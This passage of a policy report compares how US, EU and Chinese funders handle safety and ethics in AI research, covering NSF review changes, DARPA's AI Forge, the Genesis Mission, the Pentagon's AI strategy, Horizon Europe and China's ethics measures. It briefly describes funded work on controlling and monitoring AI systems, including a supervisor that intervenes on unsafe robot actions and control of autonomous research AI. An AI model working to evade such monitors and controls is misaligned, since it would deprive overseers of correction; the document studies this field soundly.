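NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, a staff memo from the director's office dated December 1, 2025, cut the minimum number of reviews for a full proposal from three to two. A qualified NSF employee may write one of the two if the agency cannot find enough outside reviewers. Programme officers may recommend an award without a panel discussion when the individual reviews support it, and panellists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal that an officer has set aside. Most panel summaries should be no longer than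 five sentences. The Consortium of Social Science Associations noted in *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* that this conflicts with the board's wish for more detailed reviews, particularly of broader impacts.

Officials insisted that the process would stay rigorous and that outside review remained a hallmark. The changes should help all applicants, including those with speed-focused projects, if NSF meets its target of giving 75% of applicants a decision within six months. Nobody has measured how the changes affect the quality of decisions, but a panel with fewer readers and less discussion has fewer chances to notice a harm that the applicants overlooked. Stanford's panellists often noticed issues that applicants had missed, but they were looking for them.

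In a less conspicuous part of the memo, which may matter more, NSF now discourages its staff from negotiating with applicants before an award unless they must do so to reach a decision or ensure that a project complies with the law. It also told divisions to drop local policies that require applicants to respond to reviews. At Stanford, researchers change their plans at that stage. If NSF put Section 10343 into its instructions, staff could presumably negotiate over ethics as a matter of legal compliance. Until then, an officer uneasy about a project has less room to ask for a safer design.

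### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF has also supported AI safety more directly. In 2023 it launched a fund reserved for this work, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF announced $10.9 million for the first 11 projects. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. That equals 46% of the first awards, although some of it may have gone to later ones.

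Most of the projects concerned machines that act in the physical world. A team at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, find those in which it fails, and improve it to prevent the same failures. Princeton researchers planned to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, worked on power systems that must cope with events unlike those in their training data. Two of the 11 projects dealt mainly with generative AI. Harvard researchers wanted mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on the output of such systems.

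The programme's terms made it harder to relabel other work as safety research. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, states that safety takes more than better accuracy, efficiency and scale. Researchers had to specify precisely what their system would guarantee and provide rigorous evidence for it, from experiments, mathematical proof or both. The ambulance team could not have qualified by renaming its work on accuracy. It would have had to state, for instance, how often the model might rank a cardiac arrest too low under conditions worse than any in its data, and give evidence for that figure.

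Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said the agency considered safety "paramount" to the responsible expansion of AI. The awards are better evidence of NSF's interest in safety than his statement, because NSF committed money to them. But the $10.9 million awarded is about 0.1% of the agency's $9 billion budget for 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. The archiving alone does not show that NSF lost interest, because funding calls often close after a few rounds.

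### The terminations of April 2025

On Friday, April 18, 2025, NSF began cancelling active grants. *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025) reports that the agency had ended more than 400 by the following Monday. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, put the number at 402 and the savings at $233 million. NSF said that the awards, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation and disinformation, no longer matched its priorities. It said that research on misinformation could "infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens."

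One of the cancelled grants funded AI literacy work by Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. It had more than a year left, and Fiesler had thought it "totally safe". NSF gave no official reason for the cancellation. Fiesler suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary had drawn attention to it.

The agency also changed what it expects under its broader impacts criterion. It used to give credit for drawing women, minorities and people with disabilities into science. Such activities must now create opportunities for all Americans and must not favour some groups over others. Critics objected that Congress had written wider participation into law in 2010. NSF made the change without waiting for Congress or for the board's review.

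The direct damage to technical AI safety research was probably small. A programme director told the newspaper that most of the awards cancelled up to then came from two divisions concerned with education and equity, and NSF did not name AI safety or research ethics as a target. Work on the social effects of AI was more vulnerable. Research on misinformation was no longer a priority, and a project on AI literacy lost its funding. Nobody has published a count of the AI ethics grants among the 400.

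The cancellations may also affect how frankly applicants write about harm. In the months before them, officials had searched NSF's awards for words related to diversity and equity, and a Senate committee had listed 3,483 projects it called "questionable." At Stanford, the most common risks included bias and worsening inequities. If NSF ever asks applicants to describe risks to society, those who answer candidly will have to use some of the same words. They also know that NSF can cancel a grant after awarding it. NSF told the researchers who lost their grants in April 2025 that they could not appeal.

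## American defence and energy programmes in 2026

About fourteen months after it cancelled those grants, NSF partnered with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the Pentagon that funds risky research with a possible military use, to launch a fund for safety research called AI Forge. It pays only for work on making AI understandable, controllable and hard to attack. Two other federal initiatives of 2026 prioritise speed. The Genesis Mission pays scientists to make discoveries faster with AI, and under a new Pentagon strategy, the armed forces must adopt AI as quickly as they can.

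### Why DARPA pays for safety research

In its announcement *AI Forge* (June 1, 2026), DARPA argues that companies neglect many AI problems that matter for national security because the solutions have no immediate commercial use. Universities could work on these problems but lack the huge models and computing power of the leading AI companies. The AI Forge programme is meant to bring universities and companies together, with the government choosing the problems and paying the researchers.

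The funding covers three areas of research. Interpretability research tries to find out why an AI system behaves as it does. Control research develops ways to keep a system doing what people intend and to correct it when it does not. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants, sets five research challenges in each area. The challenges draw partly on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

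DARPA justifies the programme entirely on military grounds. The armed forces need AI that works when lives depend on it, acts faster than people can supervise, connects securely to old equipment and passes strict certification. An officer who cannot tell when a system is likely to fail has good reason not to use it. DARPA therefore expects the programme's safety research to speed up adoption.

This is a narrower aim than preventing harm. DARPA describes control as getting AI systems to "reliably execute human intent", and a system that reliably carried out a cruel order would meet that description. But the agency also wants to lay the groundwork for human control over future, more capable systems, a danger missing from the risks recorded at Stanford. Some people concerned with that danger welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum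 where many AI safety researchers write, calls it a crucial step towards getting alignment research used in government and the military. (Alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend.)

Some of the challenges are close to capabilities research. One, listed under interpretability, concerns ways to check the results of AI systems that do science, but DARPA says it also wants to advance such systems. Another concerns AI that keeps learning while in use. DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits of this learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. In NSF's version of the announcement, the NSF official Erwin Gianchandani said that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". The agencies state both aims openly, so this isn't safety relabelling, but anyone adding up federal spending on safety research would have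 to decide how much of such a project to count.

### What AI Forge has paid out

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, described plans for several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The AI Forge website lists a lower ceiling for the first round, $1.5 million per project plus computing time. Ten awards at that ceiling would cost $15 million, about 5% of what the Department of Energy offered in its first Genesis call.

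Riverside Research administers the programme and collects the applications. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A council selects some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. The winners negotiate a contract with Riverside Research and demonstrate their results to the council at the end of the project. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and foreign researchers without permanent residency need separate approval to take part.

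DARPA wants even its safety research done quickly. It asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected and, if not, what usually held them up.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, though these only described what each university could do. In August 2026, the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. For the second round, described in AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the organisers replaced the 15 challenges with nine. They added a fourth area, assurance, which means gathering evidence that people can justifiably rely on a system for a particular mission. One of the new challenges is to control AI that does research and development on its own. The organisers promised to release the next schedule on October 23.

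AI Forge is clearly a reserved fund, and DARPA has described its subjects so precisely that other work could not easily be relabelled as safety research. It is weaker evidence of a shift in spending, because DARPA's programme page describes the response from universities but does not list any winners.

### The Genesis call and its criteria

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy followed with a call for proposals on March 17, 2026, offering $293.76 million for work in 21 areas, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The areas range from manufacturing to nuclear physics.

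The call has two phases. In Phase I, a small team receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI can greatly improve a particular piece of research, such as the search for a new alloy. After six months the Department of Energy decides whether the team may compete for Phase II, which supports larger teams for three years. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) estimates that a Phase II award will total $6 million to $15 million and warns that only a small fraction of Phase I teams will get one. The other projects end after Phase I. Teams that already have strong results can apply for Phase II directly.

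This timetable favours projects that prioritise speed. A team that spends its first three months looking for ways its model could fail has only three more to produce the result its future depends on. The team can ask to postpone the decision by up to three months to finish planned work, so careful testing is still possible, though the schedule does not reward it.

The Department of Energy's call *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists five criteria in descending order of importance, with questions to guide the reviewers. None of the five criteria is about safety, although two of the questions mention it.

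| Criterion | Where safety comes in |
|---|---|
| Scientific or technical merit and impact | For applied projects, "improved safety" is one example of better performance |
| Technical approach and feasibility | For applied projects, reviewers ask whether the plan considers environmental impact and safety |
| Team, resources and management | Not mentioned |
| Commercial potential (applied projects only) | Not mentioned |
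| Budget and cost-effectiveness | Not mentioned |

Safety is therefore a small part of the scoring for applied projects, and the reviewers' questions for fundamental research do not mention it. In the first row, safety is something the technology might improve, so a team whose AI makes a reactor safer could earn credit without showing what happens when the AI is wrong. Reviewers ask every team whether it has identified "potential challenges and risks", but because this question falls under a criterion about feasibility, most applicants will take it to mean risks to the success of their project.

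The department is much stricter about foreign influence than about safety, which is at most a small part of an application's score. It checks every application for undue influence by foreign governments, separately from merit review, and can refuse to fund a team if it finds a serious risk that the team cannot reduce. Applicants cannot appeal.

The 41 administrative and policy provisions that apply to awards include some ordinary safety rules. One covers environmental, safety and health standards for work at the department's facilities. Another concerns screening for synthetic DNA and RNA, which is meant to stop people from ordering the genetic material of dangerous organisms. Judging by their titles, none of the 41 deals with AI safety.

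There is a reasonable case for leaving a safety and ethics criterion out of the call. Many of these projects will produce tools for specialists, such as a model that predicts how a metal corrodes, and engineers will test the metal before they build anything with it. Asking every team about the dangers of AI might only produce "not applicable" answers like those NeurIPS received in 2020. The case is weaker for biotechnology, which is one of the call's topics and can raise the same dual-use problem as Stanford's toxicity-prediction project. The Department of Energy could ask teams in such fields an extra question without burdening those who study metals.

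The Department of Energy also funds some work on protecting AI itself. *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (University of Arkansas, August 2026) announced a project to protect the AI that helps detect faults in the power grid.

### 278 projects and $5 billion

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announced 278 projects on July 22, 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and more safely and to cut their operating costs. Its funding is almost four times the $16 million maximum in the call's official listing, the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2026).

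*DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (Markon, 2026) reported that the call drew about 5,000 submissions, whereas a major call usually draws a few hundred. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put the figure at over 5,000, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission*. If all of these were full applications, roughly one in eighteen succeeded. With so much competition, applicants have good reason to spend their limited pages on what reviewers score.

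The Department of Energy announced the winners less than twelve weeks after the Phase I deadline of May 1, under half the time that NSF aims for. It also prepared standard agreements for quick signature. In an April webinar, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), department officials told applicants that they could negotiate the terms but that doing so would delay their funding.

A team short of time will probably sign the standard agreement, which leaves less room for the kind of discussion Stanford's ethics panel has with researchers. But officials can still ask for changes, and even after selecting a team, the department may require special terms or withdraw its offer before it pays.

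The White House announced a much larger sum on the same occasion. Its *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments by more than 15 agencies, worth about 17 times the amount in the March call. These commitments include research awards, future calls, datasets and the use of research facilities, so the $5 billion is not all new money for researchers. It also covers more than the 278 projects, which are the Department of Energy's share of a wider effort.

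The White House listed 18 scientific and technical challenges for this effort, among them childhood cancer, cheaper electricity and the early detection of biological threats. None is about the safety of AI itself, though several could carry serious risks if the AI failed or was misused. Agencies plan to build laboratories that run experiments autonomously, to predict how living systems behave, and to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. They may well attach safety rules when they fund this work, but in the announcement they mainly promise faster results, and the overall goal is to double the country's research output.

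### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders an AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and concludes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

The strategy covers buying and deploying AI as well as research, so it is not directly comparable with a grant programme. It begins with seven "pace-setting" projects, ranging from AI agents that help manage battles to a service that gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Each project had to show something to its first users within six months. Each armed service, command and defence agency also had to name at least three more projects, and the department's chief AI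 office ranks this larger group by speed and impact.

In a ranking of that kind, a project that pauses for three months of safety tests scores lower on speed. It could make up some of the difference on impact, because a system that keeps making mistakes won't help a mission much. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. Those measures would reveal frequent, visible errors, but a rare and disastrous failure might not show up in them until it happened.

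Hegseth also gave suppliers a deadline. The department wants to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and will treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". The department has to fit any testing of its own into those 30 days, unless the supplier gives it access before release.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. The barriers Hegseth wants to remove include slow hiring and contracting, but also rules on testing, evaluation and certification.

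The memo also limits what suppliers may forbid. AI companies often ban certain uses of their models, but Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. Award conditions usually add a safeguard, but this one removes any limits a supplier has set that are stricter than the law. A defender of the clause could say that elected lawmakers, rather than companies, should decide what the armed forces may do. That argument is weaker where lawmakers have not yet decided, as with many military uses of AI.

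### The case for speed and the legal objection

The military argument is that delay can also do harm. AI models improve so quickly that a year-long approval process would give soldiers an outdated tool, perhaps against an enemy with a current one. Officials may be too cautious because an accident caused by a system they approved is easier to see than the lives a delayed system might have saved. Some problems also appear only in use. The memo calls for getting feedback from operators within days and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt.

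Some of the delays are also wasteful. Hegseth, for example, wants offices to accept one another's security approvals for software, so that a program cleared by one does not have to repeat the whole process at the next. If the first check was sound, dropping the second does not reduce safety.

The argument is too general. Hegseth estimates neither risk and applies the same rule to very different systems. A chatbot's mistake about travel policy wastes an afternoon, but a system that misidentifies a target may kill civilians. The harm caused by delay also varies. A system that defends a ship against incoming missiles may be worth fielding with known faults, but that does not justify rushing a system that recommends whom to attack.

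Legal critics object that the strategy treats oversight as an obstacle. The board cannot waive requirements set by Congress, such as operational tests for major weapons, but many other safeguards exist only as department policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use. Reviews of new weapons by military lawyers are also largely a matter of policy, because the United States never joined the treaty that makes them compulsory.

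The memo does not abolish these reviews or permit unlawful attacks. The law of war still requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, even when their equipment was acquired quickly. But commanders rely on testing to know whether an AI system can make that distinction, so if the board waived the tests, a commander could break the law unintentionally. How serious the objection is therefore depends on which requirements the board has waived, and for which systems.

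AI Forge comes from the same department, and one of its sponsors is the chief AI office that ranks projects by speed. The two policies are compatible if the Pentagon fields AI now and improves it as the research comes in. However, the pace-setting projects were due to show their first results in July 2026, while AI Forge had no active projects that August. Each AI Forge project runs for twelve months, so the first finished results could hardly arrive before the second half of 2027. Hegseth's strategy does not require any deployment to wait for them.

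### When a state's AI laws count against an applicant

AI Forge began as one line in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan also directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and to limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective. The Office of Management and Budget was to lead this work, within the limits of existing law.

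Stanford requires applicants to show that they have thought about harm, whereas under this instruction an applicant could lose funding because its state has tried to prevent harm by law. Suppose two universities propose equally good versions of the ambulance model with the same safeguards, but one is in a state that requires companies to test such systems for discrimination. An agency that considered the law burdensome could prefer the other university, even though neither university had any say in the law.

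The administration reasons that federal money achieves less where local rules slow its use, and that companies cannot easily follow fifty different sets of rules. This is most plausible for deployment, since a grant to put an AI system into hospitals may well accomplish less in a state that makes this hard to do. It is less plausible for a laboratory study, because state AI laws mostly regulate products and their commercial use.

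In July 2025, three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have tied some federal money to a pause in state AI regulation. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and make the states concerned ineligible for part of the federal broadband fund. He also told agencies to examine whether they could require states receiving discretionary grants not to pass such laws or, if they already had them, to agree not to enforce them while they received the money.

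These conditions fit grants to state governments best. A university, even a public one, cannot promise that its state will stop enforcing a law, because it has no power over the state's attorney general. The order also leaves agencies to work out what their statutes allow. Under the Constitution, Congress controls federal spending, so a state that lost money could argue in court that the agency had no authority to add the condition.

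The Genesis call came three months after the order, so it helps show whether the policy reached research grants. The Department of Energy lists factors that officials may consider in addition to merit, such as the balance of its programmes, an applicant's past performance and a commitment to sharing results. The list does not include state AI law, and it does not appear in the titles of the 41 provisions for awards either. Officials could still consider state AI law under "relevance" to the department's priorities, because the term is loose, but applicants had no notice that it would count.

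AI Forge does not seem to exclude universities on this ground either. Its participants include the University of Colorado Boulder, although President Trump's order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. They also include several campuses of the University of California, whose state passed a safety law for the most powerful AI models in 2025. However, these universities have only joined the pool of possible applicants, and the council had not started a project with any university when the website published its August count.

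## Ethics review of funded AI research in the European Union and China

The European Union (EU) and China both require ethics review of some AI research, unlike most of the American programmes of 2026. In the EU, researchers must pass the review to receive a grant from the main EU research programme. China's rules apply to universities, hospitals and companies, regardless of who funds the research.

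### Research and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and regulates many others, but Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development of any AI before it is sold or put into service, except tests in real-world conditions.

The Act classes AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, so the ambulance model would have to meet strict rules, for example on data quality and human oversight, before a city could use it. The model is exempt from those rules while the team trains it on old recordings, but the exemption does not cover a trial on live calls. A model that biologists build to study proteins can stay outside the Act as long as they use it only for research.

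Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid holding back innovation. They wrote in the Act's preamble that researchers should follow recognised ethical standards, but did not assign anyone to check. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply. Even so, a grant application is one of the few occasions on which a public body can ask what a piece of AI research might lead to, and companies that pay for their own research do not have to submit one.

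### The questions on the application form

Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, fill in a table of yes-or-no questions on subjects ranging from human embryos to AI. The European Society of Endocrinology reproduces the AI question in *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*: "Does this activity involve the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence?" Applicants who answer yes must explain whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address any concerns. SQUASH's *Ethics appraisal procedure* (2025), a template from Slovenia, uses the same wording.

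Applicants give the answer in an ethics self-assessment, which has two sections of up to 5,000 characters each, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). They can add an annex if they need more room.

The form has only one question about AI, but the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) breaks it down into several. (The Commission is the EU's executive and runs the programme.)

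| Question about the AI system | What applicants must supply |
|---|---|
| Could it "potentially stigmatise or discriminate against people"? | Measures to avoid bias, discrimination and stigma |
| Does it "interact, replace or influence human decision-making processes"? | How people will keep meaningful control, and how those affected will know that AI is involved |
| Could it harm society or the environment, including through "plausible alternative uses"? | Why the project needs this technology, what the risks are, and how the team will reduce them |
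| Does it raise other issues, such as covert or addictive AI? | A detailed risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks |

The ambulance team would have to discuss callers with strong accents, say whether a dispatcher can overrule the model, and consider who else might want software that analyses frightened voices. Its risk assessment would have to cover the period after the project ends and the software is deployed. These requirements go well beyond the one-line denial that the US Congress was willing to accept from NSF applicants. A European team that cannot yet identify the risks must describe how it will look for them or explain why it does not need to.

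The Commission also warns that some aims may be "inherently problematic", including AI that manipulates people or creates attachment or addiction. This warning could apply to a robot companion for lonely people, since users might become attached to it.

The guide dates from July 2021 and still describes the AI Act as a proposal awaiting adoption. A Commission presentation from March 2026, Fernandez-Ranada's *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), nevertheless refers applicants to the guide. Eureka, a network that supports international innovation projects, has revised its own version sooner. The list of changes in its *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026) includes new text on the AI Act in July 2023 and again in June 2025.

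### Ethics does not affect the score

Scientific reviewers rank Horizon Europe proposals without considering ethics. In its briefing for reviewers, *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), the Commission tells them they "do not need to comment on ethics", because successful proposals go to a separate ethics review. The care a team takes over its ethics self-assessment therefore does not affect its score. As at Stanford, the ethics reviewers do not have to weigh scientific merit against possible harm.

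Reviewers can still score one part of safety, which the Commission calls technical robustness. This includes accuracy, resistance to attack, and a fallback plan for when the system fails. Since the 2025 funding round, however, applicants have had to demonstrate robustness only if the call for proposals requires it.

The Commission presents this change as a simplification, and it is sensible for many projects. A historian who uses AI to transcribe old letters, for example, should not have to write about cyberattacks. But robustness matters a great deal for the ambulance team, and it now counts towards the score only if the officials who wrote the call asked for it.

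### Screening, assessment and the grant agreement

Ethics experts screen the proposals that did well enough to reach the main or reserve list. They clear a project if they find no ethics issues. If they find ordinary issues, they flag them and normally leave the researchers to handle them under existing law, but they can also require an independent ethics adviser or a later check.

Projects with serious or complex issues go on to a full assessment. In slides from 2022, the European Commission included in this group any research that could violate fundamental rights or significantly harm the public, and any project where the experts gravely doubt the team's ability to control the risks. The University of Ljubljana's guide gives the example of AI that involves cooperation between people and machines. The ambulance model might well qualify, since dispatchers would work with it all day.

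At least four outside experts carry out the EU's ethics assessment. They can clear a project, clear it on conditions or ask for more information. Fernandez-Ranada explains that a refusal requires a second assessment, which the experts may request only in exceptional cases, when they cannot devise suitable conditions. If the project fails the second assessment, the EU cannot fund it.

The conditions become obligations in the grant agreement. The experts could, for example, require the ambulance team to submit an independent adviser's report before it tries the model on live calls. The self-assessment also becomes part of the agreement, so a promise the team made to win the grant can bind it afterwards. The Commission can check or audit the project while it runs, and researchers must report any substantial new ethics issue. In the terms used earlier, the procedure is a funding gate that also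 produces award conditions. On paper, the funder can hold researchers to their promises more firmly than Stanford can, since HAI's final report does not have to cover them.

A security screening, separate from the ethics review, covers results that criminals or terrorists could use, or that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The ethics experts handle other kinds of misuse, such as surveillance technology that could restrict civil liberties. A project like Stanford's toxicity predictor would need both reviews, because it raises a weapons risk as well as ordinary questions about its data and users.

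### From 55% of projects to 9%

According to the Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), 14,969 funded projects had completed their ethics review by January 2025. The experts attached specific ethics conditions to 1,406 of them (9.4%) and cleared the rest. Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, 55% received conditions.

The Commission thinks it likely, but not proven, that the fall was caused by its reform of the procedure, which was meant to spare most applicants work. Research is unlikely to have become so much more ethical in a few years. Under the new approach, experts can note an ordinary issue without turning it into a condition. The researchers still have to deal with the issue, because every grant includes a general duty to comply with ethical principles and the law, but nobody necessarily asks them how they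 did.

The figures cover every research field, and the Commission does not break them down for AI. They also leave out refusals, because they count only projects that received money. The number of AI proposals that the experts flagged, restricted or refused is therefore unknown. The time that the review adds is also unknown. The Commission says that the whole process can create "a considerable workload" but lacks the data to estimate it.

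More than 60% of surveyed grant holders described their experience of the self-assessment as at least moderately positive. But all the respondents had won funding, and they were judging how pleasant the process was, not whether it prevented harm.

It is not known whether the lighter procedure misses more problems, because the Commission does not monitor the quality of the appraisals. The Commission reports that it has not heard of any increase in incidents, but this offers limited reassurance because it does not look for them systematically.

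Critics of EU ethics review can point to iBorderCtrl, a Horizon 2020 project that received about €4.5 million. Its researchers tested software meant to detect from travellers' faces whether they were lying to border guards. The project had an ethics adviser and went through ethics review. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who considered the technology pseudoscience, sued in March 2019 to see the project's documents, including its ethics reports. In 2021 the EU's General Court granted only partial access, to protect the project participants' commercial interests. Without full access, outsiders cannot judge whether the ethics experts asked the right questions. A defender of the project could still argue that research exists to test doubtful technologies.

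### The programme for 2028 to 2034

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor programme with a budget of €175 billion, about double the present one. According to a summary by BILL, a service that tracks legislation, the proposal would simplify funding by making fixed lump-sum payments central and allowing at most seven months from application to grant signature, down from eight in most cases. The ethics review has to fit into this period, so a difficult AI project would have slightly less time for it.

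Lump-sum grants could help make up for the time researchers spend on ethics paperwork. The European Commission estimates that they already save a typical project 96 to 128 person-days of financial reporting. There is no similar estimate for ethics paperwork, but this saving is large enough that reformers who want to free up researchers' time could start with financial reporting.

In June 2026, EU governments agreed most of their negotiating position on Horizon Europe, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). They want the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists, to keep choosing projects "based solely on the criterion of excellence", so ethics would remain outside the ERC's ranking. They also want Horizon Europe to protect the values in the EU's research pact, which include research ethics. These broad principles leave open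 how many projects would get a full ethics assessment.

Horizon Europe funds only civilian research, but governments want the European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that backs new companies, to also support defence and dual-use start-ups. Members of the European Parliament had already raised concerns about dual use and simplification in October 2025, as Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of 'Horizon Europe' 2028-2034 proposal* reports.

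The Commission already has ethics questions for the separate European Defence Fund that it could use for such companies. Applicants to that fund must state which functions of a weapon are autonomous, whether AI could make it indiscriminate, and how people will keep meaningful control. The fund's rules exclude lethal autonomous weapons that can select and attack people without such control. Hegseth's Pentagon memo, by contrast, lists testing and certification rules among the barriers to remove.

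### China's 2023 rules

China's general rules are in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which the Ministry of Science and Technology issued with nine other bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission. The measures took effect on December 1, 2023. They cover research on people, their data and laboratory animals, and research that involves none of these but may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Most projects in this last group would not go to an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States.

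An institution that does sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee of at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the institution. The committee examines whether a project has social value and whether its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits. For work on algorithms, it also considers fairness, transparency, reliability and whether people can control the system. It can approve the project, require changes or reject it, and each decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present.

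Some research then needs a second review by experts whom a provincial government or national ministry appoints. The ministry's list of such research has seven entries, three of which are especially relevant to AI:

- systems that merge people and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

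The ambulance model would clearly belong on the list if it sent ambulances by itself, but if it only advised a dispatcher, its developers could argue that it was not highly autonomous.

The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and the government's experts have another 30 days to respond, so a listed project can wait about two months, or longer if the committee extends its deadline in a complicated case. Two members can conduct a simplified review of low-risk projects. After approval, the committee reviews each project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list, and can suspend or end it.

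These measures make approval a condition for doing the research, with or without public money, rather than a condition for receiving a grant. If someone violates them in a state-funded project, the body that manages the project must organise the investigation and punishment under its own project rules, and the institution must cooperate and discipline those responsible. The measures do not specify whether researchers lose their grant or have to pay it back.

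### The AI measures of 2026

In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a public consultation on separate ethics review rules for AI. The ministry and nine other government bodies adopted the final version on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026), and announced it on April 3. The rules are in force, though the government calls them a trial.

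Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains an unofficial translation of the new measures, which keep the 30-day limits but give committees more detailed criteria. Committees must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under controllability, for example, they ask whether a system would withstand extreme situations and whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation. The second review now has its own list for AI, with the same three types of system in slightly different words.

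An institution without a suitable committee can hire an ethics service centre to do the review. The same centre may not carry out both the first and the second review of a project. Researchers who disagree with a decision have three working days to appeal, and if their grounds are good enough they get a new decision within seven.

A project may also skip the second review if China's existing rules require the developer to register the system or obtain approval, and if that process includes ethics. These rules cover generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) explains the exemption as a way to avoid duplicate work. Some of the country's best-known chatbots could skip the second review, but their developers would still need approval from a committee or service centre.

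Supporters emphasise the help the measures offer as much as the control they impose. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), called them an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of China's system of science ethics. According to an explanation of the measures in China Electronics News, small companies will get more support to reduce their compliance costs. Geopolitechs describes ethics review as a service that companies can now buy.

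Geopolitechs compares China's ethics review system to the regulation of medicines, because developers need approval before they start and officials can stop them later. This is a heavy procedure for a small software project, unless it qualifies for simplified review. SESEC considers the Chinese risk categories broader than the AI Act's and more dependent on general principles. Almost any popular recommendation algorithm can influence public opinion to some degree, and a researcher cannot easily tell how much influence is enough to trigger a second review.

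The political purpose of the ethics rules is a more fundamental worry. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In its introduction to the translation, the centre writes that committees would have to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". A committee that follows such rules well could shield the government from criticism while also protecting patients from a faulty medical system.

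### Little evidence of enforcement in China

In May 2026 China's industry ministry launched a pilot programme for AI ethics review in the provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Its tasks include guiding institutions in setting up ethics committees and "exploring the building" of service centres, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The 2023 rules already required committees for sensitive AI research, so the programme suggests that committees were still missing or inexperienced in some places two and a half years later.

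The Chinese government should have the data to show how well the system works, because every institution has to register its ethics committee and its listed projects on a national platform and report on them by March 31 each year. But there seem to be no public figures on how many AI projects the committees have reviewed, changed or refused, or how often anyone has been punished. The AI measures contain no penalties of their own and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research.

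### Who decides, what counts as harm, and urgent work

| | Horizon Europe | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The funder, with advice from outside ethics experts | The institution's committee or a service centre, plus government-appointed experts for listed work |
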